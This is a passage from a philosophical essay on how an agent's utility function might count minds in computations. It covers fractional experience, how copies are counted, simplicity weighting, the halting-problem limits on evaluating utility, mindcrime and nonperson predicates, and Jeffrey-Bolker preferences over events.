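Parts of the last kind have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of performing 1,000 operations without error. We can imagine parts whose reliability ranges from certainty down to pure chance, and Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears suddenly somewhere in that range. The number of experiences could therefore be a fraction. An unreliable computer might have 0.85 of a mind, and a partly divided one 1.78. A pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 feels exactly the same, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers instead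 of two. We could also say that the number of minds is indeterminate, though Bostrom thinks fractions would make the concept more precise.

Bostrom uses the idea that experience can come in fractional quantities to criticise an argument by Chalmers about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips. Chalmers thinks the person's experience couldn't fade during the replacement, because a rational person would notice bright red turning to pink. But if the quantity of experience fell and its quality didn't change, red would still look red and the person would notice nothing. Chalmers therefore needs another reason to think experience wouldn't fade, though Bostrom's objection doesn't show that it would.

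Fractions also create a loophole for an agent that wants to reduce suffering. It could replace a computer's parts with less reliable ones and repeat the run until every part happened to work. The person would go through the same states as before, but the successful run would contain less pain. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* treats as an open question whether two equally intense pains could differ in their degree of consciousness.

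### Three minds instead of two

A causal criterion seems to favour Duplication, since each computer has its own working parts. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that it gives the wrong number of minds. Suppose two parity switches receive the same pulses. Call the pair A when both switches are up, B when both are down, and broken when they disagree. If both start in the same position, the pair changes between A and B whenever each switch flips, so it is a parity machine too, and there are three machines in all. In the same way, two identical brains would make three minds, because we can treat each neuron and its duplicate as one part of a larger brain. If we say instead that a mind can't contain another mind, only the larger mind is left. Pruss thinks there are obviously two, and rejects standard functionalism.

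One might reply that a system isn't a mind if it contains a smaller mind. But Pruss imagines replacing a tiny part of your brain with a tiny conscious person who does the same job. You would still have a mind, and so would the tiny person. One might also reply that the pair of brains is two separate systems. Pruss responds by adding an observer who would blow up both brains if they ever got out of step. They never do, so the observer does nothing, but the pair now has an unmistakable way to break. Functionalism then seems to imply four minds (one for each brain, one for the pair and the observer's own) where there should be three.

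Any group of copies forms a joint machine, so n copies make 2ⁿ − 1 minds. Ten copies make 1,023 minds, and an eleventh brings the total to 2,047. An agent that counted this way would neglect everything else to make more copies, like the agent that kept a counter running.

Integrated information theory avoids this result for brains that don't affect each other, because cutting the pair into two brains removes nothing, so the pair has a φs of 0. Chalmers's criterion needs an extra rule, such as not counting a system if each of its parts contains the matching part of a smaller system that implements the same computation. This excludes the pair but not the tiny person's host, since the tiny person runs a different computation. But half of a copper wire also carries the signal, so the rule should treat half of a computer as a smaller system only if the two halves could respond independently, as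 Bostrom requires.

### Copies that the theory cannot count

Kosoy and Appel's theory agrees with Unification, because α records whether the physical facts depend on a computation's result, not how many times the computation runs. α is the same whether one lamp or two show the result. Kosoy says that two exact copies therefore count the same as one, except indirectly, when they take part together in a more complex computation. For example, if two copies meet and talk, their conversation is a further computation, and V can assign it its own value.

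Ogren's version allows many more preferences about copies that have different experiences. Suppose a selfish agent has two copies, with losses of 10 and 40. Under the original theory, the agent can care only about the copy that is better off, so its loss is 10. Under Ogren's version, it could also use the average, 25, or the worse loss, 40. Exact copies still count only once, however. If a third copy has exactly the same experiences as the one that loses 40, the average over all three is 30, but the theory treats this case the same as the one with two copies.

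Quantum mechanics can also produce copies with different experiences. Kosoy originally expected the theory to imply that quantum randomness doesn't normally split agents into copies. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample in which there must be some chance that the agent exists with two different observations. It also finds that the original theory is typically more optimistic than ordinary quantum probabilities, because the theory gives extra weight to outcomes with lower losses.

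### Copies that are hard to find

If we weight decodings by their simplicity, the value of a second copy depends on how many bits it takes to find. Suppose the first copy takes 200 bits to find. If the second also takes 200, adding their weights gives twice as much of the person, but if it takes 210, it adds only about a thousandth as much as the first. If we count only the shortest decoding, the second copy adds nothing in either case.

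Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About* raises a problem for this view by asking whether you could tell two of your brains apart just "from the inside", without outsiders examining them. Only an outsider could know how many bits it takes to find a run. Nothing in the life of the person who takes 210 bits to find suggests that it should count for a thousandth as much.

Kosoy and Dai discuss such penalties in the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. Kosoy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds it suspicious that later events should count for less just because they take more information to locate. Kosoy replies that without a penalty for distant places, minds that form by chance, known as Boltzmann brains, would dominate the total.

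Suppose a universe lasts forever, but ordinary people live only in its first 2^60 seconds, or about 36 billion years. After that, a brain forms by chance about once every 2^1000 seconds. If every brain counts equally, ordinary people make no difference to the total, because there are finitely many of them and infinitely many chance brains. The weighting instead halves a brain's weight for each extra bit needed to locate it. It takes at most about 60 bits to say when an ordinary person lives, but about 1,000 for one of the earliest chance brains. If they are otherwise equally easy to find, the ordinary person gets about 2^940 times the weight. Later chance brains generally get even less, and their total weight stays small.

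Instead of using a clock, a decoder could search for "the first brain to form after the stars burn out", which might take only 300 bits. The weighting penalises long descriptions, so a distant event with a short description can still get a lot of weight.

Dai, the commenter who saw no strong argument for this particular penalty, gives the example of the time 3^^^3 seconds after the universe begins. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. It takes only a few symbols to write, while most numbers of similar size take an unimaginable number of bits. Dai isn't sure we should care much more about what happens at that time than at a random time of the same order of magnitude.

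We might describe 2^1000 in 20 bits, while a random number of that size takes about 1,000. On this view, an agent would rather give one person a happy second at exactly 2^1000 seconds than give 2^900 people a happy second at a random time of that size. The agent would also favor times just after 2^1000, since "2^1000 + 5" is short too.

Kosoy replies that we can imagine a universal machine running on random bits, where each output is a universe. An output can start partway through the history of another universe, and more outputs start at times that are easy to describe. In this picture, those times really do have more instances. Kosoy's agent also still cares about the distant future, because a late period of one universe is the beginning of another.

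Dai asks how we know that reality is like this, which machine it runs on, and why only the output should count. A program that outputs history from 3^^^3 seconds onwards still has to compute everything before that. If we cared about what happens in this hidden computation, it would greatly dilute our concern for the part that the program prints. This objection is especially strong against the 2009 design, in which the agent's utility function receives whole execution histories, including the hidden parts.

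In response to these questions, Kosoy suggested treating only the product of the prior and the utility function as meaningful. But Kosoy says that even then, an agent with a computable utility function can't entirely remove the advantage of easily described places.

### One happy life or two

Suppose a happy life is worth 100. Running it once subtracts 10 from the total value, and a second identical run subtracts another 30. In the table, one run counts as one whole person, so its net value is always 90.

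| What counts | Amount of the person in two runs | Net value of two runs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causal systems | 2 | 160 | Two runs |
| Separate systems and the pair | 3 | 260 | Two runs |
| Dependence on the computation's result | 1 | 60 | One run |
| All decodings, second run 1 bit harder to find | 1.5 | 110 | Two runs |
| All decodings, second run 2 bits harder to find | 1.25 | 85 | One run |
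| Shortest decoding only | 1 | 60 | One run |

Under the simplicity weighting, a single bit changes the decision. Switching programming languages can easily add or remove a bit, so the agent's decision may depend on the language used, which has nothing to do with the two lives.

Counting exact copies once has a different problem. Suppose that for 1 more unit, the agent can change the colour of a curtain in the second run. The runs are then different computations, and if both lives count in full, the net value of two runs rises from 60 to 159. It is hard to believe that a curtain's colour could add this much value. Likewise, if two people are drowning in simulations that differ only in the colour of a curtain, the agent could halve the total suffering by making the curtains match.

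A defender of Unification can let V count nearly identical lives as one. But lives can differ by any amount, so V would need either a threshold of difference above which two lives count separately, or a weight for the second life that grows with the differences. With such a weight, a nearly identical second life might count as 0.01 of a life, and the curtain would no longer matter much.

Bets raise a further difficulty for anyone who counts copies as evidence but not as value. In the earlier example, three copies of a person must bet on the colour of their room, with one in a blue room and two in red rooms. Suppose the two red rooms are identical. If copies count as evidence, each person should think red is twice as likely as blue. But if the two people in red rooms share one experience of winning, betting on either colour leads to one happy experience. Someone who cared only about these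 experiences would be indifferent between the bets, despite thinking red was twice as likely to win.

An agent that added up happy lives would find the life with the most happiness for the resources it used and run it as many times as it could. Many people would prefer a world with a variety of lives, even if it contained somewhat less happiness. They can value a second identical happy life less than the first and still accept that each copy has its own experience. Few people would want to discount a second identical drowning in the same way, so a utility function that matched both reactions would have to treat copies of happiness and copies of suffering differently.

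## Whether the utility function can be evaluated

After a designer has chosen an implementation criterion, decided how to count copies and written down V, the agent still has to apply these choices to its world-programs, some of which run forever. No algorithm can do this for every program, even if the criterion only involves looking for a short string of bits.

### Why no algorithm can check every program

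Let the string 010 stand in for a person. Suppose D is an algorithm that takes any program and correctly determines whether 010 ever appears in its memory. We could then use D to find out whether any program q ever halts:

1. Write a program q′ that simulates q but stores every bit as two identical bits side by side, writing both in the same step. Every unbroken row of 1s then has an even length, so 010 can't appear.
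2. Add an instruction to q′ that writes 010 if the simulated q halts.
3. Apply D to q′. If D answers yes, q halts. If D answers no, q runs forever.

But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, we could write a program that ran the algorithm on its own text and then did the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. So D can't exist.

The argument works for any pattern we can keep out of the simulation and add at the end, whether a parity switch or a mind. It doesn't apply to a criterion that gives the same result for every program, as the simple mapping more or less does.

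If the pattern appears, the agent will find it by running the program for long enough, provided that it can recognise the pattern in a finite stretch of history. If the pattern never appears, the agent may have to search forever. It can prove that some programs never produce the pattern, such as one that only prints zeros, but no method works for all such programs.

A device that answered halting questions would solve this. In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy and Dai discuss whether an agent could come to trust an alien artifact that seemed to be such a device. Kosoy thinks there would always be a simpler hypothesis, that the artifact reports whatever follows from some set of axioms. Dai replies that such an artifact would sometimes fail to answer, so enough tests should rule out any simple set of axioms. Kosoy responds that the agent can't know which questions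 an unknown set of axioms leaves open. Kosoy also states a theorem that if a program can test an infinite sequence of answers, becoming certain of that sequence and rejecting every other, then some program can produce the sequence. No program can produce the answers to all halting questions, so no program can fully confirm them this way.

### Approximate answers

An approximate value of the utility function U may be enough for the agent. Suppose events at step t can change U by at most 2^−t. After 20 steps, the agent knows U to within about a millionth, whatever happens later. A slower discount takes longer but works the same way. A utility function is computable in this sense if an algorithm can calculate it as closely as we like. The algorithm stops after reading finitely many bits, so the rest of the history can't change the value much.

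Some simple preferences don't meet this requirement. Kosoy imagines an agent that can press a button at any time. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more step, so it may wait forever and end up with 0, a problem called the procrastination paradox.

Kosoy attributes the paradox to a jump in the utility function. A history can be written as a sequence of bits, with a 1 at each step when the agent presses the button. Pressing only at step 1 gives 1000…, pressing only at step 2 gives 0100…, and so on. These histories converge to 0000…, because each matches it for one more step than the one before. But each of them has a utility of 1, while the utility of 0000… is 0.

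Kosoy therefore proposes that utility functions should be upper semicontinuous. If the histories h₁, h₂, h₃, … converge to h, then

U(h) ≥ lim sup U(hₙ).

The right-hand side is the highest level that the utilities keep returning to or getting close to. Utility can then jump up at the limit, but not down.

To see why this helps, suppose that at every step n the agent could still achieve utility of at least v. Then for each n, some history hₙ matches the agent's actual history h for the first n steps and has utility of at least v. These histories converge to h, so the utility the agent actually gets, U(h), must also be at least v.

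Every computable utility function meets the condition, but so do some that no algorithm can compute. One example is an absolute ban on suffering, which gives 1 to a history in which nobody ever suffers and 0 to every other history. In a sequence of histories where the only suffering comes later and later, every history has a utility of 0 but the limit has a utility of 1, and the condition allows this upward jump. An equally absolute wish for someone to be happy, which gives 1 if anyone is happy at least once and 0 otherwise, fails the condition for the same reason as the button.

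Dai points out that an agent's decisions often depend on whether a program halts. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to devote resources to a search for fast solutions to a large class of hard problems. Kosoy answers that the agent only needs to know whether the search would succeed by some time T, because a later success wouldn't justify the resources. This seems right for rewards that lose value over time. The answer doesn't help with the ban on suffering, since a drowning in the distant future violates the ban as much as one today.

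### When the average is infinite

The agent also has to average utility over programs, and this average may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, if utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

The proof assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that an algorithm can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. It also assumes that an algorithm can find finite sequences of perceptions that guarantee as much utility as we like. The main steps are:

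1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in some list outputs. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each program that outputs a number N, construct an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent perceptions worth at least N.
3. The probabilities of these environments fall no faster than some computable function allows, while their utilities grow as fast as B. For infinitely many of them, probability times utility is therefore at least 1.
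4. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 can't settle on a finite number.

If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility is similarly undefined or minus infinity.

De Blanc defines utility on perceptions, and admits this may be the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. But the same construction works if utility is defined on execution histories. If every happy life adds 1 to U, we can write a short program that contains 3^^^3 happy lives, and the universal prior lowers its weight far less than those lives raise its utility.

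Kosoy assumes a bounded utility function because its average is always finite. But the bound also means that extra lives eventually add almost nothing to utility. Suppose U = N / (N + 10^10), where N is the number of happy lives. The first ten billion lives raise U from 0 to 1/2. If there are already 10^20 lives, another ten billion raise it by only about 10^−20.

### People inside the calculation

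Even when an agent could find out whether a program contains people by running it, running it may create those people. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes an AI that tries to predict the humans around it, including what they say about their own experience. Its most accurate model of a human might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If the AI tried trillions of such models and deleted the inaccurate ones, it might kill trillions of people.

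Arbital's *Mindcrime* takes its title from Bostrom's suggested term for harm of this kind. An AI might also cause it by imagining alien civilisations in detail, or by modelling future versions of itself. The entry mentions a method that finds the best prediction by running many possible simulations of the environment. Dai's agent would be an extreme case if its "mathematical intuition" worked by running programs, because it would create everyone in the worlds on its list before deciding which world it preferred.

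Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for every program that isn't. A program passes if the test returns 0, which guarantees that it isn't a person. A program that gets a 1 may or may not be a person. Designing such a test seems easier than defining a person, because we only need to know some features that every person must have. But Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Nonperson predicate* that a test that passes only rocks would be safe but useless. The test also has to pass enough programs for an AI to do its work, and in 2008 Yudkowsky had no test that did.

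The halting argument doesn't rule out such a test, since the test can return 1 whenever the answer is uncertain. But the argument limits what a designer can approve in advance. Arbital notes that we can't approve every model of gravity, for example, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that runs a person.

Whether a particular test is safe depends on the implementation criterion:

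| What the test passes | No people if | May create people if |
|---|---|---|
| Every program on an ordinary computer | Experience requires living matter | The right computation is enough |
| Playback of stored brain states | Each state must produce the next | The right sequence of states is enough |
| Programs whose states take too long to decrypt | Only easily readable computations count | Causal organization decides |

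Yudkowsky suggests collecting several tests and running a program if any one of them clears it as containing no person. This is reasonable only if every test is certain to be correct. If ten independent tests each have a 1% chance of wrongly clearing some program that contains a person, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one does. An agent that is unsure which criterion is right should instead run a program only if every plausible criterion clears it. But if the agent treats the simple mapping as plausible, it can't run anything, because even a clock might be a person.

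A test that is right about most programs may still fail when an AI searches for the best model that the test allows. The best models of people will tend to be people themselves, so the search will favour any such model that the test misses, such as an ordinary simulation of people disguised as a model of gravity.

The check itself can also do harm. If we run a program to ask it whether it is conscious, any conscious being it contains will already exist by the time it answers. A commenter on Arbital's entry adds that a sufficiently complex analysis might create people even without running the program. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty in asking an AI to work out what consciousness is, because the AI would have to do so without simulating anyone conscious.

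Paul Christiano replies in the comments that an AI could avoid the worst cases with only a rough understanding of people's views. It would soon realise that Yudkowsky would object to being literally simulated, and it could avoid doubtful cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI could learn to judge such cases well without simulating people along the way. I find Christiano's answer convincing for models of humans, because an AI knows when it is trying to predict a human. I find it less convincing for arbitrary world-programs, because the AI may not know that there is anyone to predict.

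In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism, a drowning simulated in the agent's own calculations counts like any other drowning. Because of the monotonicity principle, this gives the agent no reason to avoid such simulations in the original version, but in Ogren's version the agent has a reason to use rough methods when a full simulation would be harmful. V still has to identify which programs represent people, which is the same problem a nonperson predicate is meant to solve.

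Avoiding such simulations may hinder learning, so the theory's developers suggest letting the agent disregard those run on a single trusted computer. Anyone who existed on that computer would then have no protection.

### Preferences without complete worlds

These problems arise partly because U has to evaluate complete worlds. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent doesn't need such a function. He criticises what he calls reductive utility, the view that the agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and that a computable function gives each one a value. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about consciousness, this function must contain a "consciousness-detector". Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have the same standing, because the agent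 infers both from its experience.

He uses a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences attach to events. An event is anything that the agent can regard as true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and we can combine events using "and", "or" and "not". Each event p that the agent considers possible has a probability P(p) and a desirability Des(p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the equation that connects them:

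Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p), summed over all i.

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are separate ways for p to be true that together cover every case. Suppose a patient is in pain, with an 80% chance that the pain is mild (−10) and a 20% chance that it is severe (−60). The desirability of "the patient is in pain" is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−60) = −20. We could divide severe pain further, but we don't have to continue until we reach complete worlds. Bolker's version has no complete worlds, because every event can be divided further, for example by how a coin would land.

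Bolker proved that we can describe an agent's preferences in this way if they meet certain conditions. The most distinctive condition, Averaging, requires that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both.

The framework lets the agent evaluate the button problem without reading an infinite history. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to first pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on, so the expected value at the start is 0. If the agent hasn't pressed the button after three days, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1/9, and the expected value is about −7.8. The agent can therefore see that pressing the button now is better.

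*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) gives two further reasons to prefer events. The agent can have beliefs about its own choices, because they are events like any others. It also doesn't have to rank possibilities it considers absurd, such as a coin toss that controls whether there is a nuclear attack. Dai's agent needs a value for every program on its list, while an agent with preferences about events can leave out any program it considers impossible.

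But working with events doesn't always avoid uncomputable quantities. A reviewer of Demski's post imagines that someone chooses a program at random before the first day, and that the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can easily simulate any finite number of days, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary precision.

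Demski prefers logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved. The agent revises its expectations so that nobody can easily find a set of bets that exploits them. It doesn't need exact answers to halting questions, but it can be wrong about them indefinitely. If delay has some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it. Demski considers this coherent but accepts that we might strongly object to a system that behaved this way.

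### What "someone suffers" means

An agent of this kind can have a strong preference against the event "someone suffers" without having a rule that detects suffering in every possible world. People seem to be in the same position. But the agent still has to connect this event with others. Let p be the event that a certain world-program is the real world, and let s be the event that someone suffers. If s and its negation are both possible given p, then

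Des(p) = Des(p and s) · P(s | p) + Des(p and not s) · P(not s | p).

If the world is worth −50 when someone suffers and 0 otherwise, and P(s | p) is 0.4, then Des(p) is −20. The probability P(s | p) plays much the same role here as m did in the sum over computations.

The framework doesn't determine this probability. Two agents could satisfy Bolker's conditions and agree on every detail of the clock that counts from 0 to 4, yet one could be almost certain that the clock implements a suffering parity machine and the other almost certain that it doesn't. The reviewer also says that a complete theory would have to explain what language the events are in and how observations change their desirability.

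Demski's approach has one advantage over a fixed function, in that it lets an agent know everything about a world and still be uncertain about its value. Reductive utility rules this out. An agent that works with events can know every bit of a program's history, still be unsure whether someone in it suffers, and then change its mind after hearing a good argument. The approach suits people who think there is a fact about what a process implements.

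The framework also doesn't explain how a designer could give an agent this concept. An event that the agent labels "someone suffers" has the right meaning only if the agent connects it with the right evidence. If the connections come from human faces and voices, they may work well for people on Earth but give little guidance about a creature the size of a galaxy. They might also lead the agent to prevent screams instead of pain.

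The most reliable way to estimate P(s | p) for an unfamiliar program may be to run it and see what happens. If someone in the program suffers, the agent may have caused that suffering by running it, even if the program turns out not to be the real world.
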